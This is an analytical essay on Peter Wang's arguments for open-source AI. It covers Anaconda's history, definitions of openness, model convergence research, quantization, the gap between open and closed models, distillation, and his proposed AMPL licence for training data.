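# Peter Wang's case for open-source AI models and open ecosystems

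## Peter Wang and the lesson he draws from Python's history

Peter Wang is a software developer and entrepreneur in Austin, Texas. He and Travis Oliphant founded Anaconda, a company that distributes the programming language Python along with thousands of free packages for working with data. In recent years he has argued that people should build AI in the open, using models that anyone can run and inspect and data whose authors agreed to its use. He bases much of this argument on his account of how Python became the standard language for data analysis and then for AI, a history he took part in.

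### Career and commercial interests

Wang took a physics degree at Cornell and then spent fifteen years writing software in fields including geophysics, financial risk and medical imaging, according to Anaconda's biography of him, *Peter Wang*. In the 2000s he worked as a consultant with Python's early scientific tools and saw industry beginning to adopt them. In *Open Source AI Governance*, a summer 2025 interview on the podcast What's Up with Tech?, he recalled that he and Oliphant bet that the tools were ready for ordinary business analysis. They founded Anaconda in 2012 as Continuum Analytics. At the same time they helped start PyData, the community of conferences, meetups and free software libraries that made Python a normal choice for data work.

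According to SaaS Club's *Anaconda*, most large companies had by then invested in Java-based systems such as Hadoop, and the founders funded their own software by selling consulting and training. In his conference keynote *Enterprise Data Science Comes of Age*, Wang (2022) said he had believed in 2012 that cloud computing and graphics chips would let any business rent a hundred or a thousand times its old analytical power by the hour, with no capital outlay. He says he did not foresee the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, and he thinks nobody else did in 2012 either.

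Wang became chief executive in October 2019. His announcement, in BigDATAwire's *Anaconda Appoints Peter Wang as CEO* (2019), promised that Anaconda would set an example of how a company can get along with an open-source community. In High Signal's *What Comes After Code?*, a podcast interview recorded in February 2025, he told Hugo Bowne-Anderson that he had taken the job on an interim basis, stayed for years and much preferred technical work. In January 2024 Anaconda (2024) made him Chief AI and Innovation Officer, in charge of the AI Incubator, an internal research group, and kept him on the board. He still held that title in September 2026. Anaconda's *The Leadership Team* lists David DeSanto as the current chief executive, so the company's statements in 2026 are not necessarily Wang's.

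Anaconda makes its money by helping cautious companies use free software. It checks packages for vulnerabilities, confirms that they run on the customer's hardware and lets administrators see what their staff are using. Wang described the problems this work addresses to SiliconANGLE (2025) as "very unsexy but concrete day-to-day pains". Since May 2025 the company has sold a platform that does similar work for AI models. In July 2026 it bought Kilo Code, an open-source coding tool (Anaconda, 2026). Kilo Code's gateway sends each request to one of more than 500 models, some of them open-weight and some from the frontier labs, according to Kilo's *AI on Your Own Terms*. Anaconda then cut about 14% of its roles and reorganised around secure packages, curated models, its platform and its partnerships, as DeSanto explained in Anaconda's *To our community, customers, and partners*.

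This gives Anaconda a stake in the policy argument. When it backed an industry letter on open-weight models in July 2026, Anaconda tied its support to a product whose selling point is "never being locked into one model or one vendor". In a companion statement, it added that open weights deliver on their promise only when someone builds a layer that makes them safe to run in a large organisation. Anaconda sells that layer, but its interest is in choice more than in openness, since Kilo's customers can pick closed models too. The company would suffer most if everyone settled on a single vendor. Wang's recommendations would help Anaconda sell its products, but he was promoting free data tools long before there was an AI market to protect, which is a reason not to attribute his views simply to his employer's financial interests.

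### What "open" means for a model

The terms used for free software are settled, because a licence either grants the right to use, study and change the code or it doesn't. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) explains that this isn't true of AI, because a model combines code, training data and weights (the numbers that training produces), and its maker can release some of these and withhold the rest. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run, whether or not the maker discloses the data. An open-source model comes with enough information about its data, code and training for other people to study, change and rebuild it. A closed model's weights stay private, and people can use it only through the owner's service.

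People disagree about how much openness is enough. James Landay, who directs the Stanford institute, wants the code, the tools and either the training data or an auditable account of it. Wang's stated standard is at least as strict. In webinar remarks that Anaconda published, he said that an open-source model should include its training data, and that "nobody wants to talk about their training data". By that test, most models that companies advertise as open source are open-weight. Anaconda acknowledges this in the same post, but then uses "open source AI" in the looser sense. The code-hosting site GitHub had more than five million AI-related projects by late 2025, up from a million in 2020, but the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* warns that public availability on this scale does not necessarily mean meaningful openness.

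### Busy people and small tools

Wang told High Signal that he used to think of open source much as other programmers do, as a licence and a habit of sharing code, but thirteen years of running Anaconda changed his mind. He now finds the licence less interesting than the cooperation it allows, in which skilled people work on a shared project, no one gains at another's expense, and the result is worth far more than the capital invested. He adds that most of these people are not revolutionaries. They have jobs and retirement accounts and pay their taxes. They also do some very good work outside the market and give it away. A lot of that work is drudgery, such as chasing a bug that a user has only half described.

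Python's data libraries show what he has in mind, because each author could start from software that already worked. NumPy, which Oliphant created, gives Python a fast array, a grid of numbers on which one command can do arithmetic all at once. Lex Fridman, introducing Oliphant in the *Travis Oliphant* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, called NumPy the foundation of tensor-based machine learning in Python (a tensor is an array with any number of dimensions). Wes McKinney's pandas builds on such arrays and adds labels to the rows and columns, so an analyst can load a table of sales and total it by month. Matplotlib draws charts from the same arrays, and Seaborn uses Matplotlib to produce statistical charts with less typing.

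Wang explains this layering by saying that the tools were written by busy people with other jobs, who kept each tool small and finished it quickly because they needed to use it. Hardly anyone with a day job wants to rewrite Matplotlib from scratch. Someone who dislikes how pandas loads a certain kind of file will write a wrapper for that file type and leave the rest alone. Over the years, this habit produced a set of tools that fit together, though nobody had planned it.

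Wang thinks venture capital has spoiled this for AI tools. He says people who build new frameworks for AI agents (programs that use a language model to call other software to carry out a task) are often trying to raise a first big funding round. That takes attention, which means GitHub stars, a handsome website and good parties. A framework that does only one small thing and relies on a rival's work is hard to pitch to investors, so they each try to cover everything and want developers to think about the problem their way. Developers can't tell whether a tool is any good or whether the company will exist in a year. Wang would rather investors waited until a few projects had won devoted users without funding, and then funded those.

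Bowne-Anderson offered some support from a course he had recently taught on building software with language models. He spent a week on agent frameworks, and nearly all his students, including some from Meta, Ford and TikTok, chose to write plain code after looking at what the frameworks did. This was only one class, and he had told the students beforehand that they wouldn't want the frameworks. Their choice fits Wang's complaint that there are too many of these tools, but it is weak evidence about the cause. By 2012 scientific Python had a stable centre in the NumPy array, whereas the makers of agent tools were building on models that changed every few months. That alone could produce many half-compatible frameworks, even without investors. The rule about busy people also has exceptions, since Anaconda itself created Bokeh, a separate plotting library, when Matplotlib already existed.

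The company's history is closer to his advice than one might expect. It lived on consulting first and took large investments later, including a round of more than $150 million, led by Insight Partners, that Anaconda announced in 2025. Getting along with the community turned out harder than the 2019 promise made it sound. In the funding announcement, Wang, who co-founded the company with Oliphant, admitted to mistakes in listening to the community. A few months earlier, Wang (2025) had written to users about changes to the company's terms of service in *A Letter to Our Community from Peter Wang, Co-Founder of Anaconda*, which he began by saying that he owed them an acknowledgment.

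### Who did the work and who gets the credit

Wang speaks with most feeling about labour. Models that write code were trained on code from GitHub and similar sites and on answers from Stack Overflow, where programmers help strangers for free. By his account, untold millions of people contributed, but the public sees a handful of company heads, who had seats at the front of a presidential inauguration and invitations to an AI summit in Paris. He compares the volunteers to tenant farmers. A firm that adds the last layer of software can be valued at $50 billion or $100 billion, while the hundreds of projects underneath, whose maintainers meet on video calls to resolve version conflicts, go unnoticed.

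The evidence supports his premise about the volunteers. McKinney (2018), in *Modern Open Source*, cited figures from NumFOCUS, a non-profit that supports such projects, showing that pandas, NumPy and Matplotlib together had only about 15 maintainers, whose work was mostly unpaid. One pandas user who had never paid anything called himself a "customer". McKinney also says that community maintainers are prone to burnout, and Bowne-Anderson told Wang that nearly every serious open-source developer he knew had burnt out several times.

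This evidence weakens Wang's claim about capital. Open source looks very cheap partly because nobody counts the volunteers' unpaid time as a cost. Wang doesn't estimate the value they created either (he calls it immeasurable), so his comparison with ordinary markets is an impression, though a plausible one. Fifteen people maintaining software that much of the technology industry relies on would be a bargain even at very high salaries. But the arrangement wears out its maintainers, which makes it a doubtful model for anything that has to last.

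Wang has tried to pay some of it back. He told High Signal that Anaconda has put about $30 million into open source over the years. That averages a little more than $2 million a year over thirteen years, and is less than a fifth of what the company raised in its 2025 round. Anaconda incubated JupyterLab, a workspace for writing and running code in the browser, and helps maintain the older Jupyter Notebook. It created Dask, which spreads a calculation over many machines, and Numba, which speeds up numerical Python, and it adopted BeeWare, which brings Python to phones. Wang calls Anaconda's contribution a drop in the bucket compared with everyone else's work.

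Not every contributor feels wronged. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the widely used database Redis, wrote in January 2026 that he felt "great to be part of that" when he thought about language models learning from his code. He sees it as a continuation of his lifelong effort to spread knowledge, and he expects the models to help small teams compete with large companies. Willison (2026) quoted the passage with approval. Wang says that he isn't bitter either, and that he mainly wants people to name what happened. The two men could agree on nearly all the facts, but they differ over whether someone who gives code away keeps any claim on what others make of it. The older software licences, written with human readers and ordinary programs in mind, don't settle that question.

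### From software to society, and to the AI market

Wang drew broad conclusions from open source well before he applied them to AI. In Vanishing Gradients' *The Open Source Cybernetic Revolution* (2022), another podcast conversation with Bowne-Anderson, the two discussed open source as a model for how civilisation might develop, with systems that prize "local generativity over global extractive principles". In other words, people should be able to make and keep useful things where they are, without a distant owner taking the value. The episode's reading list includes Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons*, a study of how communities look after shared resources without selling them off or handing them to the state. In open source, Ostrom's lessons about shared duties and limits apply more to the people who answer bug reports than to the code. Their attention can run out, as fisheries and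 pastures do when people take too much, whereas copying NumPy takes nothing from anyone.

He has also put money behind the idea, launching a $1 million fund in December 2024 for projects on the AT Protocol, the open standard under the social network Bluesky. In a statement that appears in fromjason.xyz's *Peter Wang vowed to me he'll "kill Bluesky PBC"* (2024), he said that the network's "real power lies in the open protocol". The title refers to his promise about what he would do to the company behind Bluesky if things went badly wrong. So he was loyal to the protocol and regarded the company as replaceable.

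In The New Stack's *Python's Open Source DNA Powers Anaconda's New AI Platform* (2025), Wang made a more commercial version of the comparison, saying that companies adopting AI now resemble those that adopted open-source software years ago. Both groups wanted the open community's new ideas and also wanted to know exactly what they were running. Python entered many firms through analysts and other specialists who used it without permission because the official software didn't meet their needs. IT departments took years to accept it as more than a breach of the rules. Wang expects AI to spread the same way, through people who are not programmers, but in far larger numbers and with more room for harm.

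He also said that companies using open-source software mostly did not take in open data sets along with it, whereas an AI model is a fusion of data and code. A bank that installs pandas can read the source and run it on its own figures, but if it installs an open-weight model, it also takes in whatever the model absorbed in training, which it can't discover by reading the code. Wang raised this as a security problem before describing a product that manages it. It also weakens his parallel with open-source software, because corporate buyers mostly can't inspect today's open models in the way that made them comfortable with open software.

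### Libraries and training runs

Wang himself points out a gap in his history. Researchers build neural networks mainly with frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, which paid engineers at Meta and Google wrote. He calls PyTorch a huge boon to the community but complains that such gifts are small beside the companies' market value. That complaint is about fairness, and it leaves open whether people with day jobs could have written PyTorch. McKinney's comparison of corporate and community projects suggests why they didn't do it first. A single company can decide quickly, while a community has to build consensus, though a company may also drop the project when its strategy changes. So volunteers wrote the underlying numerical tools, and two of the largest firms in the world built much of what came next and chose to release it as open source. This history is consistent with Wang's lesson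 about cooperation, but not with the stronger claim that open communities outdo big companies without needing them.

Training a model is even less like writing a library. Someone who finds a fault in pandas can read the code, change ten lines, test the change on a laptop and submit it, and every user gets the fix in the next release. Nobody can fix a language model this way, because its weights are billions of uncommented numbers and a large improvement usually takes another expensive training run. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made this objection, according to a machine-translated summary of his remarks in Kellogg (2025), *Dario on why large open weights models are a farce*. Amodei reportedly said that developers don't contribute improvements back to open-weight models, and that "open" doesn't mean free because running a big model costs money. Amodei sells closed models,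 so he has as clear an interest in the question as Wang does. Kellogg hated the argument but granted that it had some merit.

The point is good but overstated, because developers do add to open-weight models. They publish fine-tunes, which are versions with extra training for a particular job, and quantizations, which store each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. These additions are rarely incorporated into the original model. They remain separate, much as Seaborn is a separate library built on Matplotlib, and Wang himself credits extensions of this kind with much of Python's strength. The comparison fails for the base model. Matplotlib's maintainers could keep it going in their spare time, but a base model needs replacing every year or so, and each replacement needs a wealthy sponsor willing to give the result away.

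Wang sometimes talks as though money hardly matters. At the Paris summit in February 2025, he held up his phone to show about eighty lines of NumPy that contain the core of a transformer, and argued that this was no atomic bomb and needed no secret factory. He then said a builder would also need a pile of training text and a supercomputer, perhaps somewhat bigger than a university's. The eighty lines are the part that volunteers can supply, and NumPy runs on a school laptop, but volunteers may not be able even to run the finished model. Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models of summer 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Stanford HAI, which would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each.

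He offers two ways around this. He forecasts that useful models will shrink until ordinary organisations can run their own. He also proposes that people cooperate on the training data instead of the weights, since many people can each add a little data in their spare time, provided they can set the terms for training on their contributions. He has been drafting a licence, under the working title AMPL, to let them do that.

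## Why he thinks open models can check the power of closed labs

Wang told High Signal in February 2025 that he could hardly imagine anyone still arguing that a model is a moat, the investors' word for an advantage that rivals can't copy. If he is right, a frontier lab has limited power over its customers, because they can leave for an open model that does nearly the same job. Customers will leave only if open models stay close to closed ones in ability, ordinary organisations can run them, and those organisations have a reason to do so. Wang gave grounds for expecting all three in that interview and in The Jim Rutt Show's *Peter Wang on AI, Copyright, and the Future of Intelligence* in December 2024.

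### Do large models turn into the same model?

Wang argues that the labs train on much the same data, so their models grow more alike as they get bigger. He told Rutt that a model that recognises only cats has little in common with one that recognises only aeroplanes, but general models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini all have to describe the same world from the same body of human writing. He recommended a paper on the subject, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by four MIT researchers (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024).

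A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph, into a long list of numbers called its representation. Huh and colleagues compared two models by checking which pictures each model represents similarly, because the models' lists may differ in length and the positions in them have no shared meaning. For each picture in a set, they found the k other pictures with the closest lists in each model, then counted how many of these neighbours the two models shared. If k is 10 and the models share four neighbours on average, their alignment is 0.4. Two unrelated models would score about k/(n − 1) by chance on n pictures, which is roughly 0.01 when k is 10 and n is 1,000.

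They did this for 78 vision models with different designs, training data and objectives. The models that were good at a wide range of visual tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. They then gave photographs from Wikipedia to vision models and the matching captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more often the captions it represented as similar belonged to photographs that a vision model also represented as similar. They explain this by arguing that few ways of representing the world work for many tasks, so models that have to do many tasks end up with similar ones.

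Rutt told Wang that he would have called the idea Aristotelian, mainly because he hates Plato. Fourteen months later, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, gave that name to a narrower claim. They showed that some common measures give unrelated models a high similarity score when the lists of numbers are long and the samples few. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, so comparing two 32-layer models gives 1,024 chances of a high score by luck. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the pairs, so that one model's list for a beagle might be paired with the other's list for a bus, and counting only similarity above what the shuffled pairs produced. Most of the apparent agreement about the overall layout disappeared. The models still agreed about which items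 were neighbours, though not about how far apart they were.

Whether models converge overall is still unsettled. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that the correction for picking the best layers can itself remove the signs of overall convergence, so the convergence may still be real. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming but adds that there is no consensus on what the models are converging toward. Large models do seem to sort the world in similar ways, but Wang's statement that they become basically the same model goes further than any of this work.

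Models with similar internal representations also aren't necessarily equally able. Two models may both represent a beagle as more like a spaniel than a bus, but only one may be able to find the bug in a large program. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 16 open-weight models 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The models' internal similarity averaged 0.875 out of 1 in the earlier layers, which take in the question, and 0.274 in the later ones, which produce the answer. Their scores on the questions ranged from 24.5% to 80.1%. OLMo 2 and InternLM 2.5 scored 27.9% and 70.6%, though each has 7 billion weights in 32 layers.

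Usama and Chang used one of the measures that Gröger's group criticised, and on that measure untrained networks looked more alike than trained ones. Qwen's 1.5-billion-weight model also outscored its 7-billion-weight model, which suggests that the test format affected the results. But only a very large error could explain the whole gap between 28% and 71%.

Another weak point in Wang's premise is that the convergence depends on everyone having the same data. He told Rutt that a model is ultimately a representation of its data set. If so, the competitive advantage may have moved from the model to the data, and a lab with data that nobody else has, such as a record of how millions of customers use its product, could keep a lead that no clever design would overcome. Wang partly accepts this, since he tells companies that the value lies in their own data.

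### What fits on an ordinary machine

Wang's other big bet is that models will shrink. He told High Signal that he still expected a hundredfold improvement in "model performance". He didn't say when this would happen or how he was measuring performance, but he was talking about speed and size at the time, so he probably meant efficiency.

The number of bytes of memory a model's weights take up is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. A model with 32 billion weights therefore takes 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 16 gigabytes at 4 bits, plus some working space. A well-equipped PC can run the 4-bit version.

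| Model | Weights | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small model | 4 billion | 8 GB | 4 GB | 2 GB |
| Qwen2.5, the version Rutt tried | 32 billion | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB |
| A large model of 2024 | 400 billion | 800 GB | 400 GB | 200 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

Quantization moves a model from left to right in this table but never up a row. Wang misstated this when he told High Signal that people quantize models with hundreds of billions of parameters down to a few billion and keep 85 or 90 percent of the performance. A 400-billion-weight model at 4 bits still has 400 billion weights. Getting to 4 billion takes a different model, often one distilled from the large one. This was probably a slip, because he had asked Rutt whether "32" meant billions of parameters or gigabytes. But it matters for his forecast, because going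 from 16 bits to 4 cuts memory only by a factor of four, and a hundredfold reduction would need another factor of 25 from elsewhere.

Rutt had just tested what small models lose. He tried Qwen2.5 on three coding projects and thought it was as good as GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. Then he asked it who Jim Rutt was. He estimated that GPT-4o usually got this about 99% right, but Qwen invented plausible books, speeches and companies. Wang replied that small models are good enough for most of what people do with them, if users test them rigorously and let them check facts with tools such as a calculator or a web search. He also pictured several small models working together.

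Prices have moved the way he expected. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the cheapest model of roughly GPT-4's ability became about 60 times cheaper to use in 45 months. Some of that fall came before Wang's forecast, and prices also reflect hardware and competition, so it doesn't show that models shrank sixtyfold. But in August 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek raised its price for output by between 2.3 and 4.6 times. Mozilla also reports that the best model that runs on one server was ten points below the top score on a standard index, and the best one for a single graphics chip was 23 points below. The largest open models have become too large for almost everyone's hardware, as the last row of the table shows. A given level of ability keeps getting cheaper, which helps customers with modest needs but does much less for anyone who needs the best model.

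### Keeping the version you tested

Wang told Rutt that control is his biggest argument for running your own model. Suppose a bank uses a language model to read loan applications, and the model starts to treat people differently because of their handwriting or because they write in African-American English. Five years later, a regulator asks about one refusal. If the bank kept the model, it can reload the model and examine it with better tools than existed at the time, but if the bank was renting, the version that made the decision may be gone.

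Hosted models change all the time, and Wang thinks the providers have little choice. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, and the provider has to patch them. Nobody outside the company can tell what else a patch changed. Wang told High Signal that he didn't see how anyone could ship a serious product on top of a model that changes this way.

Besides the saved weights, the bank would need to keep the exact prompt, the application as the model received it, the software version and the settings that control randomness. It could then run the case again, change one detail such as the applicant's spelling, and see whether the answer changed. That would be good evidence about bias, even though nobody could read a reason out of the weights. A closed provider could offer much the same by promising to keep a dated version running for years, but the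 bank would have to rely on the provider to keep its promise and stay in business.

Wang told Rutt that privacy, the reason many companies give for avoiding hosted models, is mostly a moot concern, because a company can rent a private copy of OpenAI's GPT model on Microsoft's Azure cloud and nobody else will see its data. He sees no difference in privacy between that and running an open-weight model. He doesn't rest his case for open models on privacy, and this concession makes the rest of his argument easier to believe.

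The events of 2026 gave Wang better examples than he had at the time. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026) recounts how Anthropic began requiring 30 days' data retention for use of its model Claude Fable 5. The US government then demanded a licence for any foreign national to use the model, and Anthropic turned it off worldwide. Fable 5 was back on price lists by August, but companies that had built products on it had no say. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, who co-founded the data company Databricks, describes a policy that let Anthropic silently worsen the answers given to people who seemed to be training rival systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski objects less to the decision than to Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to make it.

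A company that has downloaded a model is safe from all of this, but it has to run the model itself. In a developer survey that Mozilla published with the research firm SlashData, 79% of respondents used open models and 71% used closed ones, yet the share reaching production was 12 percentage points lower for open models. Respondents who gave up on open models mostly blamed operational trouble, while cost and compliance made little difference. Closed services also tend to come with the security and health-privacy certifications that large customers ask for. So Wang's bank might get a closed model past its compliance department more easily this year, but find that choice harder to defend in five years.

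### The gap in September 2026

Open models have stayed close enough to closed ones that users of closed models can credibly threaten to switch. Mozilla, which publicly supports open models, collected several measures of the gap on 1 September 2026. On the index kept by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, the top four models were closed and the next four were open. The best open model was three points behind the leader and cost 60% as much. The research group Epoch AI estimates that open models lag by about four months on average.

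Mozilla found a similar lag, 4.4 months, using the length of task that a model can finish half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means that closed models could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models could. When the best open model can handle a seven-hour task, the best closed one can handle a task of about twelve hours.

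Results vary widely around the average. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came first in a blind vote on website code and was half a point behind OpenAI's Sol on tasks in a computer terminal. Fable 5 beat it by 92 Elo points on professional knowledge work, which means graders would prefer Fable 5 in about 63% of pairings. In a test of finding several facts in a text of a million tokens (word fragments), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 41%, a gap that would matter to a law firm searching ten thousand pages. Vendors ran most of these tests themselves.

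In August, eight of the ten busiest models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, were open-weight. Chinese companies built seven of the eight. These figures probably overstate how widely customers use open models, because OpenRouter's users like to shop around. The kind of competition Wang wanted exists, but it comes mostly from well-funded firms and is not much like the spare-time cooperation he admires in Python's history.

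### Free weights and scarce chips

Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks open weights leave most of the problem of concentrated power unsolved. In an August 2026 post on X replying to the investor Gavin Baker, he argued that AI tends to concentrate power because of the scaling laws, under which models improve predictably with more computing power. He wrote that open weights help somewhat but shift power toward those with the most chips, roughly the frontier labs again and perhaps the hardware companies. He favors regulation that constrains the leading labs more than their challengers.

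Suppose two firms download the same model, but one has a hundred chips and the other has a hundred thousand. The bigger firm can run a thousand times as many copies, or let each copy work much longer on a hard problem. Wang told Rutt that letting models think for longer was changing the economics of AI, which supports Amodei's side. The bigger firm can also train the next model. Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars, far more than the cost of the supercomputer Wang describes, which is slightly larger than a university's.

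Amodei's objection is stronger for some kinds of power than for others. A bank that wants fair prices and stable terms needs only enough chips to read its loan applications, and it can rent them from several competing clouds. In a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei agreed that open weights strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers greater control. But free copies of the last model don't do much to change who makes the next one and decides what it will be able to do, and Wang has no good answer to this in either interview.

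Konwinski, rather than Wang, proposes a research commons, where scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale computing power paid for by governments, philanthropists and companies. He concedes that it wouldn't match the budgets of the largest labs, but hopes that scarcity would push its researchers toward designs and safety methods that the labs overlook. He compares it to the early internet, which stayed open because people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee made particular choices, even though telecom companies had strong reasons to want it closed. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a network protocol, unlike computing power, costs almost nothing to copy and can last for decades, and some of the largest companies in history still grew up on the open web. A commons would let good researchers stay independent and would keep more knowledge public, but it wouldn't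 give them as much power as the largest labs.

Large companies also have their own reasons to like free models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI all signed the July letter defending open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Nvidia sells chips, and Microsoft and Google rent them out, so a free model that needs many chips brings them business. A company that has fallen behind can also give its model away to undercut the leader, then keep its next model private once developers depend on the first. In *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, Scott (2026) argues that the industry's rival letters point toward the same future.

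A sponsor's mixed motives don't undermine an open model that has already been released, since nobody can withdraw the weights. Amodei considers that a danger, but it also assures customers that they can keep using the model. The sponsor can still decide not to release the next version openly. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, noted in September that a major US lab had just returned to open weights. That lab could abandon them again.

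### Learning from the leader's answers

Open models may be less independent of closed labs because of distillation, in which a company puts many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. Amodei wrote in the Anthropic statement that this takes much less computing power than training from scratch and lets Chinese labs build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. He thinks it can bring them within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. His company sells some of the models that others copy, and he gave no estimate of how much of any rival's ability came from copying. But if he is broadly right, the four-month lag is partly the time it takes to copy.

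Wang treated distillation as good news. He told High Signal that DeepSeek had distilled a lot out of GPT-4, and asked whether a frontier model had to cost $100 billion. DeepSeek's spending looks small partly because OpenAI had already paid for GPT-4. Wang also suggested to Rutt that the main use of giant models may be to produce training data and tests for small ones. If so, small models could become cheap and plentiful but still depend on the labs to improve. Some open developers work without the labs' help. A Swiss public consortium, for example, trained a model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. But Chinese companies are the ones that have put the leading labs under commercial pressure.

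Open models can provide useful competition even if they depend on closed labs. Makers of generic drugs rely on other companies to discover the medicines, but they still bring the price down once the patent runs out. Open models a few months behind can similarly limit how long a lab can charge a premium for any one ability. The comparison fails if the labs stop selling access to their best models. A drug company has to publish its formula to get a patent, but a lab can keep its best model for its own use, leaving outsiders no answers to learn from.

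## Open models need data with known terms

A downloaded model gives its user the control that Wang cares about, but it rarely comes with a description of its training data. That is a serious gap for Wang, who told High Signal that "the data is where it's at".

### What the download leaves out

In May 2025, on Techstrong TV's *The Debate Over OpenAI* (2025), Wang complained that people use "open-source AI" too loosely. He wants an open model to come with its training data and its recipe, the steps and settings that turned the data into weights, so that outsiders can repeat the process. He said only a handful of projects qualified, among them research releases from IBM and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. He expects large companies to start demanding provenance, a record of where the data came from and on what terms the developer used it.

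People can search a trillion words of training text, even though nobody is going to read them all. A bank could check whether questions from a published test had leaked into the data and inflated the model's score, and a novelist could look for her own book. Neither can do this reliably with the weights alone.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a separate definition for AI in October 2024. The AI definition is meant to carry over the freedoms to use, study, modify and share, as the organization's staff explained in *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025). A developer has to release the code and weights, and describe the data well enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer doesn't have to release data it has no right to share. A hospital could therefore train a model on patients'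 scans, describe them fully and call the result open source, which Wang's rule would not allow.

Some critics of the definition agree with Wang. *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data* disputes a comparison between missing training data and the proprietary libraries that some open-source programs rely on. It argues that you can still run the text editor Emacs on a Mac and verify what it does, but a model's data determines its output. That is a good reason to prefer the data to a description of it. But the hospital can't publish the scans under any definition, and a buyer could still learn a great deal from its description of them.

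Hardly any well-known model meets even the looser standard. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Confusingly, Mozilla listed the ten criteria of the older software definition beside this count, though those criteria don't cover training data. The sixteen also leave out some models, such as the fully open Swiss one. Half of the ten most-used open models do have a licence the initiative has approved, but the licence only covers what users may do with the files they were given.

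### Why developers keep quiet

Wang compared the state of training data to the graphite fire at Chernobyl. He told High Signal that, with one or two exceptions, developers train on material that they know would get them into trouble if they talked about it. They therefore keep it secret, which prevents outsiders from helping to improve the data. He concluded that legal safety has to come before open collaboration. Developers need to be able to publish their sources without giving plaintiffs evidence against them, and the people whose work is listed need some say in how developers use it.

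A lawsuit by authors against Anthropic fits this diagnosis. In June 2025 a federal judge in California held that training on books was lawful but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. The payment stemmed from where Anthropic got the books, which a provenance record would show.

Fear of lawsuits can't fully explain the secrecy, though. If data is now the main competitive advantage, a developer with permission for every word would still have a reason to hide how it chose and cleaned the text. Legal safety would make disclosure possible, but a commercial lab would need another reason to disclose.

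### The archive and the wine

On The Jim Rutt Show, Wang compared an image model to a file of thousands of artists' pictures, compressed and locked with a password. Anyone who types the password gets a picture out. He asked how this differs from a model that, given the right prompt, produces a picture very much in the style of an artist it was trained on. People defend the model as fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent for purposes such as parody and quotation, but nobody would defend the locked file that way.

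Yet Wang doesn't think models are archives, and later in the same conversation he called them "uncopiers". He borrowed an image from an essay by John Perry Barlow, an early campaigner for internet freedom, in which copyright protects the bottle (the particular words or brushstrokes) but buyers want the wine inside. That worked as long as nobody could get the wine without the bottle, but a language model can extract the wine without copying the bottle. Wang worries about voice actors for the same reason. If an actor signs away her recording of an insurance advert, the company may use it to train a model that does a 90% imitation of her, so each job she takes makes the next one less likely.

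If a model is like a locked archive, ordinary copyright law already covers it and nobody needs a new licence. If training extracts only ideas, copyright deliberately excludes them, because people have to be free to learn from what they read. Wang accepts this, and says that a society where someone could own a thought would be insane.

Real models do some of both. They can reproduce a song that appeared thousands of times in their data, but most essays leave only faint traces. In November 2025, two European courts reached opposite results within a week. A regional court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics and would reproduce them almost word for word. The High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy, because it didn't store the pictures it was trained on. The evidence was different in the two cases, so both courts could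 be right. Wang's proposal matters most for works that leave only faint traces, where the archive comparison is weakest.

### One essay under AMPL

AMPL is Wang's attempt to give authors a say over the models trained on their work. An author would attach terms to a work stating how developers may use it for AI, and could combine several standard terms, as people do with Creative Commons licences. A developer who trains a model on the work would have to pass certain freedoms and duties on to the model's users.

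He bases this on moral rights, the idea that people who make something keep a claim on how others treat it. French law has a version of the idea. Rutt's example was a songwriter who has given up the copyright but can still stop a Nazi party from using the song. American law recognises very few moral rights, and Wang described AMPL as a way to signal preferences, so he may have meant a moral claim more than a legal one.

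Wang doesn't appear to have published the licence's text, but he suggested some terms to Rutt. In an example of how they might work, with invented figures, a retired watchmaker publishes a 2,000-word essay on repairing old clocks. Her terms let anyone train a model on it if educators and researchers can use the model free of charge. A company that sells a product based on the model must pay once the product earns more than $10 million a year.

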